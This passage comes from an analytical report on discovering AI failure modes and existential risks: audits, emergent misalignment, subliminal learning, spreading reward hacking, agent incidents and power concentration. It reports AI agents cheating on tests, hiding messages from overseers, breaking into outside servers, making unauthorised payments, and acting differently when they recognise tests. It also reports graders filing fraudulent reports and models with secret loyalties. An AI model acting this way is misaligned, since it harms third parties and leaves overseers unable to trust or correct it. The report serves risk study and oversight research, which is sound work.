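If all the participants come from one field, they may lack expertise that the scenario needs. Experts on AI could write the grid story, but they would probably need a power engineer to say whether the transformers would burn out. A panel may also be less diverse than it looks. The Delphi panel included researchers, officials and people from business, but 79% of those who gave a region came from North America or Europe, and only nine said they worked for a leading AI company.

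A report that records conclusions without the assumptions behind them is another bad sign. If the grid scenario omits the assumption that new transformers take 18 months to arrive, readers may not know to revise the estimated loss when factories get faster. A record of the experts' reasons also shows whether ten experts agreed on separate grounds or all relied on the same article.

A scenario exercise has probably failed to find new hazards if none of its scenarios surprised anyone. Organisers can test this by asking each participant beforehand to write a private list of the hazards they expect to come up. If most of the lists already included the hazards in the final scenarios, the exercise has only collected what participants already believed. Absurd scenarios can also surprise people, so a specialist who did not help write the scenario should check that each step could happen.

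## Finding failure modes by testing models and studying incidents

Analysts can run a HAZOP or write a scenario before a system exists, but both methods depend on somebody imagining the failure. Once a model is running, researchers can test it and study what it has done, which sometimes reveals behavior that nobody had imagined.

### Testing with and without a named danger

To test for a named danger, such as help with chemical weapons, a tester writes a few hundred questions on the subject, counts how many the model answers, and compares the count with a pass mark or with other models' counts. In an open-ended search, the tester puts the model in many different situations, looks for anything odd, and only then asks whether it could be dangerous. This search produces no number to compare between models, and if the tester finds nothing, they may have looked in the wrong places.

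Red teamers, who deliberately try to make a system behave badly, can work without a fixed target. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to look for worrying behaviour and its causes, without telling them what the aim was. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could only converse with the model and had no access to its weights or training data, did not. This model did have a hidden aim to find, but red teamers normally can't assume there is something to find.

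AI agents can do some of the probing. With Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, a researcher writes a short instruction and an "auditor" agent invents a setting, plays the people in it and converses with the model under test. Another model scores the conversations so people can read the strangest ones first. Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 instructions. Some models tried to report their employer even for harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets. The auditor can try far more situations than a person could, but it may share blind spots with the model it is testing.

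Researchers can also compare a model before and after training. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) did this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, using a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. They looked for features that had become more active in a version of GPT-4o that had begun to misbehave after fine-tuning. They narrowed 2.1 million features to 1,000 candidates, then to the 10 that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. Strengthening one of these, a "toxic persona" feature, made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned model behave better.

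Some internal changes reflect only the subject of the new training data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) filters these out by fine-tuning a second model on harmless data about the same subject and ignoring the changes that both models share. Both studies began with a known kind of bad behaviour and looked for its cause. An analyst searching for unknown failures would instead have to start with the largest internal changes and ask what each one does.

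Finally, companies can look for patterns in real use. OpenAI has AI models read past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, and pick out those in which the user's mood got worse. The models judge whether ChatGPT might have caused the change and group the cases by theme. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain breaches of OpenAI's rules for its models. The method can catch faults that nobody has defined, because an unhappy user is a sign of many problems. It will miss any failure that leaves the user pleased, such as flattery or a convincing wrong answer.

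### Emergent misalignment

Researchers discovered emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes broad bad behaviour, by accident. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how researchers at Truthful AI, a nonprofit, were studying whether models can describe their own tendencies. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw the data never mentioned. When they asked the model to rate the security of its code, it answered 15 out of 100. They then asked it to rate how well its values matched human ones, and it answered 40.

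The low score made the researchers suspicious, so they asked the model for a napalm recipe. It refused, so it would have passed a test for dangerous chemistry. But when they asked ordinary questions, such as what to do when bored, it recommended taking expired medicine, and in another answer it said that AI should enslave humans. It gave malicious answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did.

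*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear in control models trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, and the apparent reason for writing the code also mattered.

Once researchers knew about the effect, they easily found it elsewhere. Wang and colleagues produced it with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and also by rewarding a model for wrong answers. Other researchers trained models on bad medical or financial advice, and those models gave malicious answers 40% of the time. Wang and colleagues got a less dramatic but perhaps more worrying result when they trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks. The model did not become broadly malicious, but it was more inclined to deceive people and undermine their oversight.

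A model that gives a malicious answer about one time in 17 will soon attract complaints. Wang and colleagues removed the effect of training on insecure code with only 200 harmless training examples, but they could do so because they knew it existed. The discovery matters mainly as evidence that developers can change a model in ways they neither intend nor test for.

### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard experiment, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025:

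1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and the marks that separate them.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists. In Nief and colleagues' version there are 10,000 of them.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

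The filter shows that Cloud and colleagues built this experiment to test for the effect, though it is less clear what first made them suspect it. Later teams deliberately looked for it. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether more complicated traits could pass between models in the same way. They adjusted a teacher so that it always tried to cheat in a chess game it could not win honestly. Students trained only on the teacher's lists of numbers then tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model before training. Students trained on numbers from ordinary teachers, or from teachers altered at random, cheated in at most 7.3%.

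AI companies often train new models on text that older models have written. If an older model has a harmful tendency, checking the text for harmful content may not stop the tendency from spreading to the new models.

Nief and colleagues think the effect is too fragile to be a reliable way for traits to spread. It disappeared when they retrained all of a model's parameters, and occurred only with LoRA, a method that needs less computing power and leaves the original parameters unchanged while training a small addition to them. Even then, it depended on the wording around the question. In one set of tests, the chance that a student model would mention wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%, but the chance never exceeded 19.9% when the researchers changed the model's opening instructions between training and testing.

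*Beyond Owls* doesn't refute this, because its students also used LoRA. The chess students had extra help too, since they learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next words as well as the words it chose. And the original preference for owls passed only between models built on the same base. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found mixed results when an AI judge influenced a student only through scores, with the trait passing in some of the 48 combinations of student, judge, text and trait but not in others. The effect is real, but nobody can yet predict when it will occur, so a company could not safely assume that its own training is exempt.

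### Cheating that spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) deliberately looked for a failure that involves several agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and wrote down each experiment's design and predictions before starting.

The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade them to tailor a program to the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. In the team experiments, agents could also read their teammates' earlier code and see whether each piece had been accepted or rejected.

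Most of the experiments used a model called gpt-5.6-luna:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
| A team record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

A company that tested this model alone would measure a 7% rate of cheating. But if 16 such agents work as a team and each makes its first choice independently, the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or about 69%. If the system accepts that cheat, most of the teammates who see it will probably copy it. When Vaid told teams that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 33% of agents, rather than 7%, cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work.

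Vaid suggests that the "accepted" label may act as permission, or that the cheat may show other agents how to pass. Both explanations are probably right. The label made a large difference, but many agents also copied cheats marked as rejected, which showed them a method without signaling permission.

Other results suggest limits to how far cheating spreads. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. After seeing a cheat, agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for the others. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds on the first problem, yet all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second. Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came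 before the system had accepted the cheat.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The results show that cheating can spread quickly among agents that share their work, but not how often this happens in companies.

### Failures that need more than one agent

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a failure that nobody planted. In May and June 2026, while OpenAI was training a new research model, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another in an internal software service. In July the company gave the model a difficult hacking test without the safeguards it uses for public products. Agents that were stuck pooled their discoveries, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to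 look for answers. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages were among those 198.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) classifies failures among AI agents as miscoordination, conflict or collusion, all of which occurred in the Hugging Face incident.

Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same aim but get in each other's way. One group's constant activity on a Hugging Face account blocked another group's work, and the first group ignored requests to pause. Conflict occurs when agents have different aims. Some agents refused to take part in the break-in, and a few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as the break-in.

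Testing a single agent cannot reveal any of these failures, because each one depends on how agents respond to each other. One agent hesitated to attack a real company because it doubted that it had permission, but it went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to. An examiner who had tested the hesitant agent alone might have concluded that it respected limits.

Hammond and colleagues also list conditions that make such failures more likely. One is the network effect, in which a small change spreads through the connections between agents. Cheating spread this way in Vaid's experiments, without the agents agreeing to cheat. Another is emergent agency, in which a group behaves as though it had a goal that none of its members started with. OpenAI saw signs of this when some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access for the group.

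The baseline list describes loss of control as something "the AI system itself" would cause, which suggests a single system. The July incident involved many copies of a few models, working on separate tasks and sometimes against each other. AI safety researchers had described this kind of failure at least a year earlier, but a weapons analyst could easily leave it out of their scenarios.

### Learning from incidents

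Laboratory tests can only cover the situations that testers set up, so analysts also collect reports of what AI has done outside the laboratory. The AI Incident Database gathers cases of "harms or near harms" from the use of AI, following the example of aviation and computer security. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also include events that could have caused harm but did not. These near misses are useful because a fault may cause no harm many times before it causes a disaster.

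An incident report is most useful if it lets others work out the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts causes into features of the system (such as its training data), the circumstances (such as a malicious instruction on a web page) and the agent's own mistakes (such as misunderstanding a request). In one of its examples, an agent with access to a user's computer made unrequested changes that left the machine unusable. Investigating a case like this requires a record of what the agent did, which tools it had and what reasoning it wrote down.

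OpenAI publishes some of its own cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had listed 19 by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. In one, an agent got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. An automated grader marked some of the agent's answers as correct and did not consistently object to how it had obtained them. In another, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet and used it to make an unauthorised payment. In the most recent, an automated grader tried to submit fraudulent reports on what it had found.

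The two cases with graders are perhaps the most useful for finding new risks, because many plans for supervising AI rely on other AI systems to do the checking. These cases show that a checker can overlook misconduct, which may train the next model to misbehave, or engage in misconduct itself.

OpenAI also chooses which cases to publish. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that the company gives priority to new mechanisms, important changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. This selection helps analysts find new failure modes, but it means the collection cannot be used to measure how common each one is, as OpenAI warns in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

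Deciding what counts as new can be difficult. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents spent about two months using DseWiki, a mostly dormant German programming site, as a message board. An AI-written summary in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) gives a count of more than 18,000 messages. OpenAI had handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident, but SiliconANGLE explains that it did not do the same here because it regarded the episode as another example of misbehaviour already described in its research. That description was broadly accurate, but it left out that the agents had used a real website without its owner's consent. Classifying a case as a known problem can make people less curious about the next one.

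### Asking what would have made a small incident large

An analyst can turn a near miss into a scenario by changing its circumstances one at a time. The first step is to work out why the harm stopped where it did, and whether this was due to a safeguard or to luck. The analyst then asks what a more capable system, wider access or a longer delay would have changed. For the Hugging Face incident, the exercise might look like this:

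| Question | What happened | A worse version |
|---|---|---|
| How long did the activity last? | Eleven days from the agents' return to the internet until a security alert led to an investigation | Nobody recognises the alert as important for months |
| What could the agents reach? | Servers at Hugging Face and a research cluster at OpenAI | Systems that control a power grid |
| What were they trying to do? | Find the answers to a test | Complete a task that requires lasting control of computers or money |
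| Could people undo it? | OpenAI stopped the tests, rebuilt the service and cancelled the agents' credentials | Copies keep running on computers that nobody can find |

Luck played some part in what happened. On 4 July the agents used the shared software service so heavily that it crashed, and engineers repairing it closed a security hole and wiped the message board. The engineers did not yet understand what the board was for, although another team at OpenAI had seen agents using it in late May. The tests resumed, and within days the agents had built a new board. In Aven's terms, the agents' use of the board was an event that other people knew about but the analysts did not.

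OpenAI calculates that its system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but the system was not running on these tests. This makes the incident less alarming in one respect, because a known precaution would probably have helped. It also means that the worse versions in the table could happen even if the best available safeguards work, because developers might choose not to turn them on.

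The Australian Medicare case shows why delay should have its own row. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June, and that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". If the agent had been able to alter patients' records, the damage would have been much harder to repair, without the breach being any more sophisticated. Doctors would have relied on the altered records for about three months, and restoring an old copy would have erased three months of genuine changes.

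None of these changes alone makes either incident existential. An attack on a power grid is already on the baseline list, and people can eventually repair a grid. The last row of the table matters most, because an existential catastrophe requires harm that people cannot reverse. An analyst has a candidate risk worth investigating if they can explain how an incident would lead to irreversible harm, not just greater damage.

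### What tests and incident reports miss

It became more common during 2025 for models to tell tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues report, and to exploit loopholes in the tests. The effect of recognition on a test result is easy to work out. If a model recognises a share r of its tests, misbehaves at rate a when it recognises them and at rate b when it doesn't, then

measured rate = r × a + (1 − r) × b

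Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests as tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 5% of the others. The measured rate will be 0.2 × 5%, or 1%, while the rate in real use may be 5%. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would make the 1% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the rate in real use.

Test conditions can also exaggerate a danger. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model would break into computer systems during the hacking exercise. Giving the model the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT reduced the rate more than a hundredfold. Comparing test results with records of real use helps with both errors. Examining a model's internal features may also help, because Wang and colleagues sometimes saw signs of misalignment there before ordinary tests detected any.

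Incident reports are biased too. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases, 24 of them from public sources, and 21 of those 24 come from documents that Anthropic publishes about its own models. The high count is far more likely to reflect how much Anthropic discloses than how badly its models behave. An analyst who used it as a safety ranking would rate the company that disclosed the most as the least safe. After the Hugging Face break-in, members of the US Congress wrote to OpenAI to ask about similar cases. They say it refused to answer, which has added to calls for mandatory reporting.

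Several things would also have to happen before a strange laboratory result could lead to extinction. In the case of subliminal learning, a widely used model would need a dangerous tendency, its developer would have to train a successor on its output, and the tendency would have to survive the rest of the successor's training, escape both testing and monitoring, and then cause irreversible harm. Nief and colleagues' results are evidence against the tendency surviving, at least when developers retrain the whole model. Researchers can test that step directly by running the experiment with the methods that large developers use.

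## Risks that people lose power gradually or to a small group

Harm is existential only if people can never undo it, and a loss of power could leave them unable to. People might hand over work and decisions to AI until they had little influence left, or a few people might use AI to take power from everyone else. Either could happen without nuclear, biological or chemical weapons and without anyone dying.

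Nonproliferation specialists have partly anticipated the risk that people lose power gradually, since *Converging Risks* described it in May 2026. The baseline list has no entry for the risk that a small group takes power. It covers states and terrorists who misuse AI, and AI that escapes human control, but not officials and executives who hold AI lawfully and then use it to seize power.

### Why institutions might stop serving people

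In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence even if AI never makes a sudden leap in ability and no AI system sets out to take control. The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them by voting and by choosing what to buy.
2. These institutions also need people. Companies need workers, armies need soldiers, governments need taxpayers, and a culture needs people to create and pass on its ideas.
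3. AI that does the same work better or more cheaply removes that need.
4. Organisations that keep people in the work lose ground to those that don't, so even leaders who dislike the change feel pressure to make it.
5. A loss of influence in one area makes it harder to resist losses in the others.
6. If nothing stops the process, people permanently lose control of their future, which is an existential catastrophe even if AI systems do roughly what their developers intended.

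Workers have bargaining power because they can withhold their work, but a strike gives them no leverage if machines already do their jobs.

Governments have needed their citizens too. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that liberal democracy is a historical aberration. He said it arose because countries needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily, and that it might not last if AI could do the work and the fighting.

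*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a government funded by AI to a rentier state, which is funded by oil or other natural wealth and has little need to tax its citizens' work. The comparison is useful, but the paper goes too far in claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia is a rich country that gives its citizens generous subsidies but very little say in how the state is run, which shows that a government can provide for people without listening to them. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, which fits the paper's advice to tax AI early, while governments still have a reason to share the money.

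A less familiar argument concerns culture. An ideology that led its followers to stop working or stop having children used to die out with them. If AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, such an ideology could keep spreading even if it harmed its followers.

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to notice this but have trouble stopping it. For example, if voters demanded a law to protect human jobs, companies that profit from replacing workers would have a reason to lobby against it and to promote the idea that human workers are wasteful.

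### When a loss of influence is permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls disempowerment permanent if people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and will never again have a realistic way to regain it. It rates human influence on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong and effective). A low score describes only the present, so a country under military occupation might score close to 0 and still recover within a few years.

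The scale also doesn't measure how influence is distributed, so a society in which everyone has a slight say might get the same score as one in which a single family decides everything. And somebody has to judge which kinds of influence matter. For example, people who no longer understand their tax system may not have lost anything important, as long as they can still vote out the government that runs it.

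The hardest part of the argument is showing that the loss of power would be permanent. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why people might find it difficult to reverse, such as competition between countries, which would put the first to do so at a disadvantage. To show that reversal would be impossible, they would also have to rule out strikes, elections, revolts and later changes of heart. No past case shows all of these failing permanently, but every past society needed its people's work, and a society with advanced AI might not.

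### Damage that accumulates

The philosopher Toby Ord describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts this "decisive" picture with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative picture, AI causes many smaller disruptions that weaken society's ability to recover, until an event that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

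Kasirzadeh's main scenario combines manipulation, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance, economic upheaval and violations of rights. These problems can make each other worse. For instance, if people distrust official statements because of fake recordings, a government will struggle to calm a run on the banks after a cyberattack. A specialist who looks only at banking or only at disinformation might see a moderate problem.

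Kasirzadeh describes accumulating damage that makes institutions fragile until they break down. In gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, institutions may work very efficiently but no longer for people. An analyst would therefore look for different warning signs of each. Slower recovery from ordinary shocks would suggest accumulating damage, but an economy that is gradually disempowering people might recover faster than ever.

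The accumulative account gives a better explanation of why a society might collapse than of why its survivors could never rebuild. Analysts have the same difficulty with nuclear winter. Until somebody explains what would prevent recovery, the accumulative scenario is strong evidence of a catastrophic risk but weaker evidence of an existential one.

A disruption can also matter without ending in collapse, by making some other catastrophe more likely. Ord calls this an existential risk factor, and the usual example is a war between great powers, which might lead to the use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, apply the idea to AI systems well short of human ability. The contribution of a risk factor is

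added risk = f × (p₁ − p₀)

where f is the chance that the factor occurs, and p₁ and p₀ are the chances of an existential catastrophe with and without it. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a great-power war this century, and that such a war would raise the chance of an existential catastrophe from 4% to 10%. These numbers are invented. The possibility of war would then add 0.2 × 6, or 1.2 percentage points. If rivalry over AI raised the chance of war to 30%, it would add another 0.6 points without AI directly harming anyone.

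Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen look for such effects in three relationships:

- **Between states.** Fear of losing an AI race can discourage safety precautions and cooperation, including cooperation on dangers that have nothing to do with AI.
- **Between states and companies.** When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. The two sides eventually reached an agreement.
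- **Between states and citizens.** Facial recognition and predictive policing give governments more knowledge of individuals and more power over them.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also compare Alphabet's annual revenue of $183 billion with the gross domestic product of countries, and rank the company 54th. This exaggerates its size, because revenue includes money that a company passes on to its suppliers, and gross domestic product doesn't count such purchases twice. The Australian dispute is better evidence of corporate power. The paper deliberately says little about how AI could reduce existential risks, so it doesn't show whether AI's overall effect is harmful.

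### Would owners and voters keep control?

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, responds to Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. He agrees that people may stop earning wages but points out that they will still own property. Suppose wages make up 60% of a country's income and fall to nothing. If machines can't own property, the people who own capital now receive 100% of the income instead of 40%. Even if AI systems somehow earned the missing 60%, a 50% tax on those earnings would return half to people, leaving them with 70% of the country's income.

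But if 5% of the population owns all the capital, the other 95% have no income of their own. Davidson accepts this and concludes that the argument implies an extreme concentration of power in a small group of people. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Gradual disempowerment* reached a similar conclusion.

Defenders of the argument reply that ownership depends on a state that enforces it. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a person who lives entirely on investments or a state payment has no other income. Legal authority can also become a formality. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, yet the King has almost no say in how the government spends the money. Critics of this comparison point out that British kings noticed they were losing power, and that Charles I fought a war over it and was beheaded. The history suggests that rulers can lose power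 while keeping their titles, but that they tend to resist first.

On culture, Davidson argues that people with money will decide what AI systems produce, that people who let AI exploit their weaknesses will visibly do badly, and that others will copy those who flourish. The reply is that culture also shapes what people want to buy. Advertising and social media already do this, and some very wealthy people spend a lot of time on content that does them no good.

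Davidson's strongest point is that truthful and loyal AI systems would warn the leaders of powerful countries and AI companies if those leaders were about to lose control. The leaders, who may number only a few dozen, would have strong reason to listen. Because they deal with each other repeatedly, each could also punish a rival who broke an agreement.

It is unclear whether a government's AI would serve the institution or the president personally. If it serves the institution, the president may end up approving whatever it drafts. If it serves the president personally, it removes a check on the president and could lead to dictatorship.

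Ordinary citizens might also have loyal assistants. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that AI systems could represent people in lawmaking they lack the time or knowledge to follow, so that laws would reflect their interests more accurately than occasional elections allow. Duvenaud doubts that this would be enough, because people with perfectly loyal assistants would still have to compete with each other. An assistant might correctly advise a shop owner to replace all the staff before a rival does. Every shop owner would get the same advice, and by following it they would together produce a result that none of them wanted.

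Handing decisions to AI may not be bad in itself. Davidson thinks well-aligned AI could make wiser decisions than people do, and that refusing its help could be a grave mistake. This is a fair objection to treating every delegated decision as a loss, but it is less convincing when people can't take back the power to decide, because they would have no remedy if the AI turned out to be less well aligned than they thought.

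Davidson guesses that a future in which everyone loses power, even though developers have solved the technical problem of alignment, is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Davidson made this guess in rough notes after a couple of days' reading. The notes also give a version of the argument for this risk that Davidson found more convincing than expected. In this version, about 20 companies in several rival blocs sell AI that never seeks power but is slightly misaligned. Customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant dangers. People who distrust such systems use AI less and found fewer companies, so they control a smaller share of the economy each year.

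### Opposition and the point of no return

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group both describe only feedback that makes matters worse. In both accounts, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička thinks this is historically implausible, because people who feel threatened by a technology organise, strike and pass laws. In Jedlička's view, a new technology creates options, but people decide whether to take them.

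A toy model shows what the disagreement depends on. Let L be the share of their influence that people have lost. Each year, competition adds rL to the loss, because every loss makes the next one easier. Opposition removes cL(1 − L), because more people object as the losses grow, but they have less influence to object with. The overall change is

yearly change in L = L × [r − c(1 − L)]

If r is 0.1 and c is 0.2, people's influence stays constant when they have lost exactly half of it. If they have lost less than half, they win it back, but beyond that point their opposition is too weak and they lose the rest. If better AI pushed r above 0.2, the losses would grow from any starting point. Davidson suggests that society can deal with the problem as it appears, but in this model that works only if people act before they have lost half their influence and r stays low. Nobody has measured r or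 c, and they may not stay constant.

Opposition to losing power can also be dangerous. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by people's expectation of very advanced AI, whether or not it ever arrives. Bank customers who expect their bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. A government that expects a rival's AI to leave it powerless might similarly attack before the AI exists. An analyst who looks only at what AI systems can do would miss this danger.

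### How AI could make a coup easier

Anyone who tries to seize a country by force needs many helpers. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to carry out orders, and nobody involved can warn the public in time. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this need by doing the helpers' work.

A large organisation can be a safeguard against a plot even when most of its members are obedient. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that all of them cooperate is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. With ten people, it is about 90%. The true difference would be smaller because real people influence each other's decisions.

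Copies of one AI model will tend to make the same decision, so replacing 990 people with them might leave a country with one chance of a refusal instead of 990. The plot becomes harder than before if the model reliably refuses unlawful orders, but if it reliably obeys them, nobody except the ten plotters is left to refuse.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three conditions that would make such a coup more likely:

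- AI systems in the army or civil service openly obey one leader, and follow that leader's orders even when they break the law.
- Somebody has secretly made widely used AI systems loyal to a person or group.
- A few people have exclusive access to AI much more capable than anyone else's, which they can use for planning, cyberattack or the design of weapons.

A head of state is best placed to create the first condition, and a senior person at an AI company is best placed to create the other two. A coup wouldn't need all three, but each depends on AI that can match skilled people at a wide range of military and political work.

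### Secret loyalties

A secretly loyal model appears to work normally while advancing the interests of one person or organisation. It could look for opportunities to do this on its own and avoid attracting attention, which makes it more flexible than an ordinary backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes a model behave in a set way when it receives a particular signal.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports the first test models with a limited form of secret loyalty. Auditors who could only talk to the models had trouble detecting it. The team limited to conversation in the earlier experiment on hidden objectives had the same problem. Both results are reasons to give auditors much more access than ordinary customers have.

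*AI Integrity* (2026) considers sophisticated secret loyalties the most severe long-term threat of this kind, because scheming is hard to detect. In June 2026 it judged that models did not yet have the situational awareness, intelligence or independence to scheme on someone's behalf, though they might soon. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face the following month showed more independent planning than that judgement might suggest, although they were not secretly working for anyone.

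Such a loyalty would be especially dangerous in a model that helps build its successors, because the model could try to pass the loyalty on to them. Its developers might then retire the original model without removing the loyalty.

### Countermeasures and objections

*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that developers write rules forbidding their models to help anyone, including the company's own executives, seize power illegally. Outside teams would test whether the models follow these rules and check the models for secret loyalties. Strong internal security would prevent any one employee from altering a model or using a version without safeguards. Developers would also tell several independent bodies what their most capable models can do, and give those bodies access to the models.

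Governments would have to ensure that their armies bought AI systems from more than one supplier and that no single person commanded enough of these systems to overthrow the government. These measures draw on old constitutional ideas about dividing power, and they would be much easier to introduce before a leader had a reason to resist them.

Sceptics can reply that a coup needs physical force as well as software. Most armies still consist mainly of people, so a plotter who controlled every computer in a capital city might still face crowds and loyal troops. This makes a coup by a company executive much less plausible than one by a head of state, who already commands the armed forces. The objection is weaker if armies automate quickly.

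Exclusive access may also be brief. If a rival company or country catches up within months, plotters have little time to act. But they may need only a short lead if they can use it to sabotage their rivals or take control of the state that regulates them.

People who used AI to stage a coup would be taking a risk too. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that they would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them, and could not easily ask other people to keep the systems in check. If the AI had aims of its own, the plotters would have made it much easier for the AI to take over. An AI that seized a country and then handed it over would have shown that it was obedient, but the plotters could not know beforehand which kind of AI they had.

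A coup in one country is usually not existential, since other countries remain free and dictatorships eventually end. Many end because the dictator dies, the dictator's allies defect or the army refuses an order. AI could make defection and refusal much rarer, and it could keep enforcing a dead ruler's instructions. To show that a particular coup would be existential, an analyst would still have to explain how the regime could dominate the rest of the world and why no later generation could remove it.

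### The baseline questions applied

The five questions that help separate familiar weapons scenarios from other risks give very different answers here:

| Question | Gradual loss of power | Seizure by a small group |
|---|---|---|
| Would the harm happen if nobody wanted it? | Yes | No, because somebody has to want power |
| Does it require a weapon? | No | Not a weapon of mass destruction, though plotters might use AI-run forces |
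| Does it depend on something scarce that authorities can withhold? | No, because ordinary legal products are enough | Yes, but the plotters may already have it |
| Does it have an identifiable date? | Probably not | Usually, though somebody may have planted a loyalty years earlier |
| Is there somebody to hold responsible? | No single person or group | Yes, but it may be the government itself |

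Chin classifies the risk from nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as intentional, caused by a single agent, and linear, meaning that one step leads directly to the next. Gradual loss of power is roughly the opposite in all three respects.

A small group using AI to seize power looks much more like a weapons threat than a gradual loss of power does, because it involves a culprit, a motive and a scarce technology. But weapons controls would give little protection against it. Export controls and security clearances keep a dangerous technology away from untrustworthy outsiders, and they rely on the people who already have it being trustworthy.

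### When nonproliferation concentrates power

Hendrycks and colleagues propose keeping track of chips and guarding model weights, and both measures tend to leave powerful AI with fewer people. If each organisation with a dangerous model has a 1% chance per year of having it stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 3% with three organisations and 26% with 30. A policymaker who considered only theft would choose the smaller number of organisations.

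If three organisations have powerful AI, someone plotting a coup from inside one of them has only two rivals with comparable AI, and a plotter inside a single national project has none. There is no data on how quickly the risk of a coup falls as more organisations get powerful AI, so the best number can't be calculated. The risk of theft is easier to calculate, which may bias policy towards secrecy.

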